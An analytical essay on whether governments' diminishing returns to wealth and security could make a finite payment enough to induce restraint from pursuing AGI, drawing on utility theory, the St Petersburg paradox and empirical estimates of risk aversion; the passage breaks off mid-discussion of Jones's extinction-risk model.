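# Do States Have Enough? Diminishing Returns to Wealth and Security, and the Price of Giving Up an AGI Gamble

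## What a government gives up when it forgoes AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Trying to build one might bring a country enormous wealth and military power, but it might also end with a system that nobody controls, or with a rival building a better one first. A government that could pursue AGI but holds back keeps roughly the position its country has now and gives up the chance of that wealth and power.

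Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe the usual objection to an international halt, which is that each state does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. The objection is strong partly because the prize is so large. If AGI could make a country a thousand times richer, it is hard to see what anyone could offer in exchange. The theory of choice under risk suggests a reply. Suppose that governments want to stay in power, keep their territory safe and have a prosperous population, but that each further gain in these matters less to them, or that their wants have an upper limit. Then even an enormous prize may be worth only a limited amount to them, and a finite offer could match it. The mathematics is sound given this premise, but it is much harder to establish whether the premise is true of governments.

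### The gamble

The AGI gamble is a state's decision to develop AGI, and restraint is its decision not to. Restraint is mutual if the state's rivals also refrain and unilateral if they do not. The gamble can end in great gain, in disaster or defeat, or in little change, for example if the technology disappoints or everyone gets it at about the same time.

A state should weigh disaster and defeat separately, because a disaster, such as a nuclear war or an AI system that escapes human control, falls on everybody, while defeat falls on one side. The worst kind of defeat follows when a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines as the ability to use AI to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. Some models treat disaster and defeat as equally bad. *International Security Applications of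 Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes one such model but concedes that the assumption is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AIs. If defeat is the lesser evil, a state that races and loses has lost less than the model implies, so racing looks somewhat better, particularly when the chance of catastrophe is low.

Roussel and colleagues do separate the two. Their model concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant domain, and has two states that each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (winner takes all). Catastrophe is worth −C to both states, and a winner who raced causes it 15% of the time. Pausing in this model differs a little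 from restraint as defined above, because one state still wins, only safely, so neither stays in its current position.

### What a gamble is worth

Economists compare gambles using a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome so that a chooser can rank gambles by their average value.

A woman earns $36,000 a year from a shop. A friend invites her to close it and join a new business. She thinks she would have a one-in-two chance of earning $144,000 a year there, a one-in-four chance of earning the same as now, and a one-in-four chance of earning nothing because the business fails. Her expected income there is $81,000 a year. If every extra dollar were worth as much to her as the one before, she would want another $45,000 a year to keep the shop.

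Few people value money like that. Suppose instead that its value to her rises with the square root of her income in thousands, so that nothing has value 0, $36,000 has value 6, and $144,000, four times as much, has only twice the value, 12. This is called concave utility. Each equal addition to income adds less value than the last, which makes the holder averse to risk. The average value of the new business is now 7.5 (half of 12 plus a quarter of 6). A sure income of $56,250 has the same value, so that is her certainty equivalent, the guaranteed outcome she values as much as the gamble. Since she already has $36,000, she would need at least an extra $20,250 a year to stay. For a state facing the AGI gamble, the equivalent of that extra sum is the price of restraint, the smallest compensation that makes the state indifferent between restraint and the gamble.

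Now suppose the upside of the friend's business is $14.4 million a year. Someone who values money linearly wants about $7.2 million to stay in the shop, while the shopkeeper wants about $3.7 million. Concavity lowers her price, but the price still grows without limit as the prize grows. Her price is capped only if her utility is bounded, meaning it never exceeds a fixed ceiling however much of the good she has. If an income above $144,000 would buy nothing more that she wants, her utility stops at 12 and her price stays at $20,250, whether the prize is $14.4 million or $14.4 billion. She has then reached saturation, the point beyond which more of a good gives the chooser almost nothing more that she wants.

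The payment also depends on the odds. If the three original outcomes were equally likely, the shopkeeper's average value would be exactly 6, and she would need no payment to be indifferent. If failure were any more likely, she would stay for free. At equal odds, the linear valuer would still ask for $24,000.

The same reasoning applies to states. A state that values wealth linearly may demand more whenever forecasts of what AGI can produce rise, and some of those forecasts have no obvious upper limit. A state with satiable aims will accept a finite payment, though that payment may still be unaffordable. Saturation can also make a deal harder to reach. A government that already has about as much wealth as it can use has little reason to give up a chance of greater safety for more wealth, so the payment has to be in a good it still lacks.

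The choice of units in a model of an AI race can obscure how much a government gives up by forgoing AGI. Roussel and colleagues fix the value of a safe win at 1, so their crucial variable, C, is the ratio of how bad catastrophe is to how good winning is. In their formulas, when two evenly matched states compete for a winner-takes-all prize with little technological uncertainty (0.1 on their scale), each will keep to a pause that the other also keeps only if C is at least about 1.6. This means catastrophe must be at least about 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Roussel and colleagues argue, from polls, expert statements and government actions, that states see losing control as increasingly bad. But C also depends on the value of winning. If a government valued victory without limit, a bigger prize would push C towards zero and remove the case for pausing. By setting the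 prize at 1, Roussel and colleagues assume that its value is bounded.

### Satiable values in writing on AI

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought into the literature on AI the distinction between resource-satiable preferences, which a modest share of the available resources can more or less fulfil, and insatiable ones. In his example, most people would take one galaxy for certain over a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible would not prefer the certain galaxy, because a billion galaxies could hold a billion times as many lives. Bostrom thought that ordinary selfish preferences were satiable, and that governments too had diminishing returns to most resources. On this view, a state will not normally stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much.

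Bostrom added two qualifications. First, many people care about rank, and no quantity of resources lets everyone come first. Second, advanced technology might make wealth useful at levels where it is nearly useless today. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the example of resources that buy more time instead of entertainment people have no time for. Returns that diminish steeply now might diminish less later, and a government weighing the AGI gamble would have to use those later returns to value what it could win.

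Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) give the fullest statement of the argument in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. The first of its two parts concerns risk. Nobody knows who will build advanced AI, or where, and most actors, they write, have "fairly rapidly diminishing marginal utility in wealth". Such actors would benefit from agreeing in advance to share part of the winnings, which would be something like insurance. They think it plausible that power also has diminishing marginal utility, at least for typical individuals, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's.

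The second part concerns abundance. With the growth they imagine, a small fraction of GDP would be enough to "nearly max out" many values. In their example, 5% of output pays for a basic income of $40,000 a year and superb health care for everyone on Earth. World output would have to grow 50 to 75 times, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, but they cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that after human-level machine intelligence the economy could double every year, or even every month. A very rich state could then give everybody else an excellent quality of life for 0.1% of its GDP, so whether it gave anything would matter far more than how much it gave.

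In this second part, Bostrom and colleagues have in mind values that meet no direct opposition and lose out to other values only because resources are short. Health care and a basic income meet this condition. A government's wish to be safe from a neighbour often doesn't, because the neighbour may see the government's weapons as a threat, and no amount of growth removes that conflict.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the assumption to the United States and China. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, supposes that both states are risk-averse about their share of future resources and that each cares about the order of magnitude of what it ends up controlling. Both should therefore prefer a guaranteed share to a contest for everything, and in the worked example a guaranteed half is worth far more to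 each side than an even chance of the whole. This kind of utility is concave but has no upper limit, so although it makes a deal attractive when the prize is a given size, it does not put a finite limit on what a state would need in exchange for giving up a chance at an unlimited prize.

Both this paper and the one by Bostrom and colleagues are about dividing what AGI produces, which is an easier bargain than paying a state to go without AGI. AGI may create a vast surplus that could be used to compensate the losers, but if nobody builds it, the compensation has to come from the resources the world already has.

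These authors all assume that states have diminishing returns, but none of them measures how quickly those returns diminish. Their examples could not settle this even if everyone agreed on the answers. A choice between one galaxy and a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies is a fair bet, because the average number of galaxies is the same either way. The bets on territory and on power over ten lives are also fair, and anyone with the slightest aversion to risk turns down a fair bet. Enthusiasts for AGI think its gamble is enormously better than fair. Whether a government would turn that down depends on how fast its returns diminish, which refusing a fair bet does not show. What most people would choose for themselves is also weak evidence of what a cabinet or a politburo would choose for a country.

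### Four things a government might want

The assumption might hold for some aims of governments and fail for others, so it needs to be tested against four of them. Roussel and colleagues, following a standard textbook of international relations, say that a state's self-interest mainly concerns survival, prosperity or position within the international system. They add that a ruling party also wants to stay in office, which can pull policy away from what is best for the country in the long run.

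Wealth is the gain from AGI that writers on AI mostly have in mind. Its definition sets no upper limit, so if its value to governments levels off, that is because they run out of useful things to do with money. Security, the probability that a state survives with its territory and independence intact, cannot exceed 1. How close states believe they are to that limit is uncertain, and so is whether AGI would move them closer to it or further away. Regime survival, the probability that the present rulers stay in power, has the same limit but can diverge from the survival of the state. Rulers may fall while the country remains safe, and rulers who expect to fall may take risks with the country that it would not take for itself.

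A state is hardest to induce to forgo AGI when its aim is relative position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security utility as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", ψ. Because this function is linear, each additional unit of lead is worth as much as the last, and a state that pauses alone loses utility whenever its rival advances. But the same formula implies that states lose little by holding back together. If ψ is 1, equal gains cancel out, so two states that forgo them lose nothing. If ψ is above 1, both are better off for having stopped.

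## How diminishing returns turn an unlimited prize into a finite price

Wealth is the aim that is easiest to put into numbers. Economists usually describe its diminishing value with the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, in which a single number, the curvature γ (gamma), sets how fast extra wealth loses value. Let c be a state's wealth, in units that make its present wealth equal to 1. The value of c is then

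u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

for every γ except 1, where the value is the natural logarithm of c. At γ = 0 each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. At γ = 0.5 value rises with the square root of wealth, as it did for the shopkeeper. At γ = 2 the formula reduces to −1/c, so half of present wealth has value −2, present wealth −1, twice present wealth −0.5, and a thousand times present wealth −0.001. The minus signs mean nothing in themselves, because only the differences between values affect how gambles rank. But the value climbs towards 0 and never passes it, however rich the state becomes. Doubling its wealth takes this state half of the way from where it is now to the ceiling, and multiplying its wealth by ten takes it nine-tenths of the way.

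Utility has a ceiling like this whenever γ is above 1. When γ is 1 or less there is no ceiling.

### The price of a chance at unlimited wealth

Suppose that the AGI gamble multiplies a state's wealth by M with probability p, and otherwise leaves its wealth at 1. The average value of the gamble is p times the value of M plus (1−p) times the value of 1. Setting this equal to the value of the certainty equivalent (CE) and solving gives

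CE = [p × M^(1−γ) + (1−p)]^(−1/(γ−1))

If γ is above 1, the term M^(1−γ) shrinks as the prize grows, and for an unlimited prize it vanishes. That leaves

CE = (1−p)^(−1/(γ−1))

The certainty equivalent no longer depends on the size of the prize, only on the chance of failure and the curvature of the utility function. The table gives its value for a chance p of unlimited wealth, as a multiple of present wealth.

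| Chance of unlimited wealth (p) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 3.16 |

The state already has 1, so its price of restraint is the figure in the table minus 1. At γ = 2, it wants 100% more than it now has if its chance of success is one in two, and 11% more if its chance is one in ten.

Even quite modest prizes produce most of that price. At γ = 2 and even odds, a tenfold prize makes the gamble worth 1.82 times present wealth, a thousandfold prize makes it worth 1.998 times, and an infinite one makes it worth 2 times. A government with these values can ignore the dispute over whether AGI would make it a thousand or a billion times richer, but the odds still matter a great deal. The price levels off more slowly when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 1.5 and a nine-in-ten chance of success, a thousandfold prize makes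 the gamble worth about 61 times present wealth, compared with 100 times for an infinite prize.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the price rises without limit as the prize grows. The certainty equivalent is M^p, so an even chance of a hundredfold gain is worth 10 times present wealth, of a millionfold gain 1,000 times, and of a trillionfold gain a million times. Forethought's example of the United States and China also assumes logarithmic utility. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1, so an even chance of winning is worth 100 units to each side. If the winner got a million units, the same chance would be worth 1,000.

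### Adding a chance of loss

The calculations so far assume that a failed gamble leaves the state no worse off, which overstates the gamble's value. A riskier gamble is a coin flip between unlimited wealth and the loss of half of what the state has. At γ = 2, unlimited wealth has value 0 and half of present wealth has value −2. The average is −1, the same as the value of the status quo, so the price of restraint is zero. At γ = 3 the coin flip is worth only 0.71 of present wealth, and the state would give up almost 30% of what it has to avoid it. At γ = 1.5 it is worth twice present wealth. A state with logarithmic utility would want unlimited compensation for giving up the coin flip, even if the loss were 99%.

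At γ = 2, the state is indifferent to the gamble when the share of its wealth it would lose by failing equals its chance of success. Even with a nine-in-ten chance of unlimited wealth, it needs no payment to give up the gamble if it would lose nine-tenths of its wealth by failing.

If the AGI gamble can also end in little change, even a small risk of disaster sharply lowers the price. Suppose γ is still 2, the chance of unlimited wealth is still 50%, and disaster means losing 90% of present wealth. With no chance of disaster, the price equals the state's whole present wealth. It falls to about 5% of present wealth when the chance of disaster is 5%, and to zero when that chance is a little under 6%.

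When γ is 1 or above, the formula gives zero wealth a value of minus infinity, so the state would refuse any gamble with even the slightest chance of losing everything. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, avoids this problem by adding a constant to the formula, so that death has a value of zero and life has a positive value. He sets the constant so that a year of life is worth six times an average American's yearly consumption. In his model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses between ordinary growth of 2% a year and an AI that speeds up growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everybody.

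At γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and up to 7.1% for immediate infinite consumption. At γ = 3, the limits are 1.9% and 2.6%. At both values, the planner accepts surprisingly little extra risk for infinite consumption rather than fast growth. At γ = 1.01, just above the logarithmic case, the limits are 35% and 93%. At γ of 1 or below, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing. This result and the price of restraint both depend on whether γ is comfortably above 1, even though Jones's planner, unlike a government, has no rivals to face or election to win.

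### Concave is not the same as bounded

People who say that states have diminishing returns could mean either the logarithm or the γ = 2 formula, since both are concave. The difference between the two emerged from a puzzle about a coin game that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli first raised in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a version in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the average winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and there are infinitely many possible endings, so the average is infinite. Yet the player wins $4 or less three times out of four, and hardly anyone would pay much to play.

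Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli (1954, translated from the Latin of 1738) proposed in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth one already has. This makes utility logarithmic. In his version of the game, the prizes start at one ducat, and the game is worth two ducats to a man who owns nothing, about three to a man with ten ducats, and about six to a man with a thousand.

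Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had already found two other answers, in a letter of 1728 that Bernoulli quotes. If value rises with the square root of money, the game is worth a little under three ducats. If any sum above about 17 million ducats is worth no more than 17 million, the game is worth 13 ducats. Cramer admitted that the second assumption was not quite right, because 100 million does give more satisfaction than 10 million. The square-root rule is concave and has no ceiling, while the second rule is a straight line up to its ceiling and so implies no risk aversion below 17 million ducats.

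Either answer works for the original game, but in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that the square root and the logarithm both fail if the prizes grow faster. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a simple case, with prizes of $10^2, $10^4, $10^8, $10^16 and so on. To someone who values money by its logarithm in base 10, these prizes are worth 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each possible ending again adds 1 to the average and the total is infinite. The same method works for any utility function that rises without limit, since for each toss some prize is large enough to have the required value. It fails only if utility has a ceiling, because after enough tosses no prize has that value.

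Beckstead and Thomas (2023) write in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a concave function is bounded only if the value of each additional unit falls fast enough. In the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, fast enough means γ above 1.

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that Menger mistakenly counted what the player stands to win but not what the player pays. With logarithmic utility, ending up with nothing is infinitely bad, so even in Menger's game there is a finite ticket price at which a player would refuse to buy. This is right about a buyer, but a government that could develop AGI and agrees not to is a seller. It already holds the chance, and a payment for giving it up adds to its wealth, so the sale doesn't bring it closer to having nothing. Menger's game has infinite expected logarithmic utility, which no finite sum can match, so no finite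 payment would compensate a seller. Peters quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's statement of Menger's result and calls it incorrect, but the statement is about the compensation a player needs, and for a seller it is correct. Bernoulli had noticed that a gamble's worth to its owner differs from what a buyer should pay. He thought the difference very small when the player is rich, but in Menger's game it is infinite.

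Another objection to requiring bounded utility is that real prizes are already limited. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) calls the requirement "methodologically inapt" because if the amount anyone can win is limited, its utility is finite even when the utility function has no ceiling. The prize on the tenth toss of the faster game is $10^1,024, which nobody could pay. This limit makes the price of giving up the gamble finite, but that doesn't help much in reaching a deal, because the price can still be enormous. If physical limits allowed AGI to multiply a country's wealth by 10^20, a government with logarithmic utility and even odds would want ten billion times its present wealth to hold back.

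### When the price is finite but enormous

Even with γ above 1, the price of giving up an unlimited prize is finite only if success is uncertain. At γ = 2, a 99% chance of unlimited wealth is worth 100 times present wealth, and a 99.9% chance is worth 1,000 times. No finite amount matches a guarantee of unlimited wealth, because utility in this formula approaches its ceiling without reaching it. The shopkeeper's utility, by contrast, reached its maximum at an income of $144,000, so an extra $108,000 a year would match even a guaranteed billion. The constant-relative-risk-aversion formula would therefore overstate the price for a government whose wants, like hers, could be completely met.

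A government that is more confident of success will therefore demand more to give up the gamble. At γ = 2 the certainty equivalent is 1 divided by the chance of failure, so a government that lowers its estimate of that chance from 20% to 10% doubles the sure wealth it would accept in place of the gamble, from five times what it has now to ten. At γ = 1.5 the same revision quadruples it. A government whose advisers are too optimistic about AGI will ask far more than the real odds justify, and anyone trying to buy its restraint has to pay a price based on the government's own estimate.

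The price also rises without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1.01 utility is still bounded, but an even chance of unlimited wealth is worth about 10^30 times present wealth, so the bound makes no practical difference. A limit can also matter little under Cramer's second rule, in which value rises in proportion to wealth up to some maximum. If a government follows that rule and the maximum is a thousand times its present wealth, an even chance of reaching it is worth about 500 times what it has. So it matters what the measured values of γ are, and whether those values, which mostly describe individuals, apply to states at all.

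Even the prices in the middle of the table are high. At γ = 2 and even odds, with no downside, the price equals the state's current wealth. If wealth means national income, the payment would have to double that income for as long as the restraint lasted, which means trillions of dollars a year for the largest economies.

### Should utility have a ceiling at all?

The economist Kenneth Arrow held that a rational agent's utility should be bounded, because otherwise the St Petersburg paradox returns. Part of the case rests on continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if B is better than A and worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The axiom fails if A is $1, B is $2, and C is a game with infinite average value. Any chance of playing C, however slight, is better than $2, and with no chance of C the agent gets only $1, so no gamble between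 A and C is exactly as good as $2.

Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, see two ways to save the axioms: ruling out gambles with infinite expected utility or bounding the utility function. With climate catastrophe in mind, they explore the second and propose functions with both a floor and a ceiling, which would also let a state put a finite value on total ruin. The philosopher Vann McGee, as reported in the online essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, further argues that, on reasonable assumptions, an agent with unbounded utility is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets it accepts one by one that together guarantee a loss.

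The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who thinks the prizes could be unboundedly good can give up continuity. Menger considered bounded utility but was not satisfied with it. According to Arrow and Priebsch, he suspected instead that people underestimate small probabilities.

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show the drawback of a ceiling on utility. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life, and dies that night. A theory of value must either reject one of the swaps (Beckstead and Thomas call this timid), approve of the whole series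 (reckless), or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. For someone who maximises expected utility, timidity amounts to having bounded utility and recklessness to having unbounded utility.

Timidity leads to some odd choices. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is already very close to the ceiling on value. Offered a coin flip between that and an hour of misery, a timid chooser would refuse to raise the prize to 10^80 years if that also added one second of misery on tails. Timidity also makes the value of helping people here depend on how well things have gone in distant galaxies, since good fortune there may have already brought total value close to the ceiling. And a timid planner can still favor long shots. In a near-perfect society, they might pass over a policy that almost certainly helps everyone for one that helps a few people, and only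 if an unlikely conspiracy theory about the past is true, because only then is there much room for improvement.

But Beckstead and Thomas think recklessness also has serious problems. A reckless chooser who accepts some very weak assumptions must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, to any certain finite payoff. He must also either rank some gambles above all of their possible outcomes or give up the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. A government with logarithmic utility would be in this position, and would refuse any finite offer to give up a one-in-a-billion chance of truly unlimited wealth.

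The objections to bounded utility are strongest for goods like lives saved, where the billionth life seems to matter as much as the first. They have less force for a state seeking wealth, because wealth is only a means to other things. At γ = 2, a state a thousand times richer than today would refuse a gamble on unlimited wealth that carried a 0.2% chance of sending it back to today's level. Such caution seems quite sensible for a finance ministry, though it looks perverse for a dying person counting years of life.

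But governments also use wealth to save lives, and AGI might save lives directly. In Jones's model, a planner with γ = 2 will accept a 4.9% risk of extinction in return for growth of 10% a year. If AI also halves the death rate, the planner will accept a 29% risk, because the value of extra years of life isn't capped the way the value of consumption is. A government that hoped AGI would cure cancer and heart disease could therefore demand a high price for restraint even if it had little use for more money.

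Another way to avoid recklessness is to ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon proposed this in 1777, with a threshold of one in 10,000. This rule would stop the devil's trades long before the end without putting a ceiling on value. But it would not lower the price of giving up the AGI gamble, because a government tempted by AGI presumably thinks its chance of success is much better than one in 10,000. With logarithmic utility, a government would still accept no finite price for a 10% chance of unlimited wealth.

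## How quickly extra national wealth loses its value

Economists have tried for decades to measure γ, because they need it to design taxes and judge public investments. Many of their estimates lie between 1 and 2, and the argument about AGI depends heavily on where γ falls in that range. If γ = 1, no finite payment would persuade a state to give up a chance of unlimited wealth, whereas if γ = 2, a state would give up an even chance of it for a payment equal to its current wealth.

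### Happiness and income

The most direct method is to ask people how happy they are and see how the answers vary with income. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, did this using six large surveys, with about 212,000 answers from people aged 30 to 55 in more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 10, controlled for age, sex, education, marriage and work, and found the γ that best fitted the link between happiness and household income. The six surveys gave values from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26. If people are reluctant to use the top of the scale, extra income will look less valuable than it is. They found some sign of this, but correcting for it only lowered the estimate to 1.24.

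At γ = 1.26, utility has a ceiling, but it is distant. Doubling a state's wealth closes about a sixth of the gap between its current utility and the ceiling, compared with half at γ = 2. Multiplying its wealth by ten closes only 45% of the gap.

These surveys compare people who live in the same country at the same time. Layard and colleagues removed differences between countries and years, because Danes may give a higher number than Poles for the same level of happiness. But AGI would make a whole country richer at once, and their method cannot detect how that would affect happiness. In the 1970s the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet Americans on average had become no happier as the country grew richer. If people judge their income against their neighbours', national wealth loses value faster than the surveys suggest, and the estimate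 of 1.26 is too low for a state. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers later disputed Easterlin's pattern, arguing that better data show happiness rising with national income too.

Researchers have also disputed whether happiness stops rising at some income. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day mood stopped improving above about $75,000 a year, although their overall rating of their lives kept rising. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people about their mood at random moments, found no plateau. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data together and concluded in 2023 that mood levels off only among the unhappiest fifth or so. For most people, Killingsworth found that mood rises steadily with the logarithm of income, which means γ = 1 and no ceiling, whereas a general plateau would have been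 good evidence of saturation.

### Taxes, saving and insurance

Other methods infer γ from what people and governments do. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) applies four of them to British data, including data on income tax, saving and insurance.

The tax method assumes that lawmakers want every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. The more steeply tax rates rise with income, the faster lawmakers must think money loses its value. Under the standard formula, γ is the logarithm of (1 − the marginal tax rate) divided by the logarithm of (1 − the average tax rate). If someone pays 20% of their income in tax and 30% on the last pound, γ is about 1.6. Under a flat tax, γ is exactly 1. Real tax schedules also reflect lobbying, avoidance and the need for revenue, so the method is only a rough guide to anyone's values.

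The saving method estimates γ from how much people change their consumption plans when interest rates move. People with a high γ hardly change them, because they want smooth consumption. British consumption grows about 0.6 percentage points faster when the real interest rate is one point higher, which implies a γ of about 1.6. The insurance method estimates γ from the share of their wealth that households insure, which rises with γ.

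*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the British finance ministry, reports a γ of 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. This estimate pools the British evidence, including an earlier estimate from life satisfaction.

The table below applies the estimates to gambles on unlimited wealth. The third column gives the value of an even chance of unlimited wealth, as a multiple of present wealth, if failure leaves the state no poorer. The last column gives the largest loss the state would risk on a coin flip for unlimited wealth.

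| Evidence | γ | Value of an even chance | Largest loss risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, six surveys | 1.26 | 14 | 93% |
| UK income tax | 1.52 | 3.8 | 74% |
| UK pooled estimate | 1.53 | 3.7 | 73% |
| UK saving | 1.58 | 3.3 | 69% |
| UK insurance | 2.19 | 1.8 | 44% |

All these prices are finite, but they vary widely. With the γ from the happiness surveys, a state would want 13 times its present wealth as compensation, which no one could pay. With the γ from insurance, it would want 80% of its present wealth. At lower values of γ, the prospect of loss does little to deter the state. A government with γ = 1.26 would flip a coin for unlimited wealth even if tails meant losing nine-tenths of the country's wealth.

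Freeman and Groom give the insurance estimate little weight because they want a number for comparing richer and poorer generations, and private attitudes to risk are only indirect evidence for that. Attitudes to risk are exactly what matter for the AGI gamble, so insurance may deserve more weight here. But estimates from risky choices are the least consistent. Layard and colleagues cite a study of game shows that found contestants close to indifferent to risk, and a study of insurance purchases that estimated γ at above 10. To explain why shares have returned so much more than bonds, γ would have to be about 30 or more. Insurance also covers losses, such as a burnt-down house, so we can learn little from it about how people would value becoming a thousand times richer.

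### The values in official rules

Some governments write γ into their own rules for judging public projects. They use it mainly to set a discount rate, which reduces the weight of costs and benefits that come later. If future people will be richer, an extra pound will be worth less to them, and γ determines how much less. The usual formula is

discount rate = δ + γg + L

where δ is the rate at which society cares less about later years simply because they are later, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and L is an allowance for catastrophe and other risks.

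For Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses a γ of 1, which gives a discount rate of 3.5% with growth of 2%, a δ of 0.5% and an L of 1%. The Green Book, the government's manual for judging value for money, uses 1.3 when it compares gains to richer and poorer people alive today. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both purposes. They judged that the best British evidence pointed to about 1.5, but surveys of experts centred on lower values, and they call 1.25 a deliberate choice rather than the result of any one method. At γ = 1.25, an extra pound for one person counts 42% as much as an extra pound for someone who consumes half as much. It would count 50% as much at γ = 1 and 25% as much at γ = 2.

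The British government has since cut the headline rate to 3% (University of York, 2026), the rate Freeman and Groom had recommended. Their figure was lower because they expected slower growth and added an allowance for rare economic disasters. The cut is not itself a sign of faster diminishing returns, since a higher γ raises the discount rate when the economy is growing.

In the United States, the Biden administration's 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the federal guide to analysing regulations, let agencies give more weight to gains for poorer people, with a γ of 1.4, and cut the standard discount rate to 2%. President Trump ordered its withdrawal in early 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, which was still in force in June 2026. That version's rates of 3% and 7% come from past returns on government bonds and private capital, so neither depends on an estimate of γ. According to Freeman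 and Groom, Sweden uses a γ of 1, Canada 1.3, Ireland a range of 1 to 1.5, and New Zealand a range of 0.25 to 1.5.

Taken literally, a γ of 1 would commit the British or Swedish government to refusing any finite sum to give up a chance of unlimited wealth. Nobody chose the number with that in mind. The difference between 1 and 1.25 matters little when officials appraise a bypass or a hospital, and they can settle it by compromise. In the AGI gamble, at even odds, raising γ from 1 to 1.25 lowers the price of giving up the chance from infinity to 15 times present wealth.

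Freeman and Groom warn that ordinary discounting fails for projects that could transform an economy, because it assumes that a project ten times as large is worth ten times as much. They want the Treasury to analyse directly how such projects affect welfare. They also say catastrophic disruption from AI may be a case where nobody can assign meaningful probabilities, though they think analysts too often use this as an excuse.

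### Can a government ignore risk?

A 1970 theorem by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind seems to make these measurements irrelevant. They argued that a government should ignore the risk of a public project and consider only its average return, because it can spread any gain or loss over millions of taxpayers. If this applied to AGI, a government should behave as though γ were zero, and its price for giving up the gamble would rise in proportion to the size of the prize.

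Suppose a country has 68 million people, each with an income of £30,000, and a project is equally likely to gain or lose £680 million. Each person stands to gain or lose £10. At γ = 1.5, each would pay about a quarter of a penny to be rid of the risk, or £170,000 for the whole country. That is 0.025% of the amount at stake, so the government can safely ignore the risk.

The theorem requires that each person's share of the project shrink towards nothing as the population grows, and that the project's returns be unrelated to people's other income. The AGI gamble meets neither condition. A larger population does not dilute a change that multiplies or destroys everyone's income, and such a change leaves no income unaffected. Suppose the project in the example were equally likely to raise or cut every income by half. Each person's stake would be 1,500 times larger than before, but the amount each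 would pay to avoid the risk would be more than two million times larger, at almost £5,900.

Many economists doubt the Arrow-Lind theorem even for ordinary projects. Freeman and Groom quote the economist Deborah Lucas, who thinks that many if not most government investments carry risks tied to the wider economy. They conclude that the British government is not diversified enough for the theorem to hold, although one respondent to their survey believed in it. The theorem doesn't justify taking risks with the whole economy, though there may be other reasons why leaders take them.

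### How much risk of extinction is wealth worth?

The possible loss is greatest when the AGI gamble could kill everyone. Jones values a year of life at six times yearly consumption. He bases this on American estimates of around $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, while the average American consumes about $40,000.

In the simpler of his two models, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a fixed yearly risk of extinction. Another year is worth it as long as

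yearly risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

with the value of a year of life in multiples of yearly consumption. If the risk is 1% a year, the cost today is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so the planner starts. As people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times consumption.

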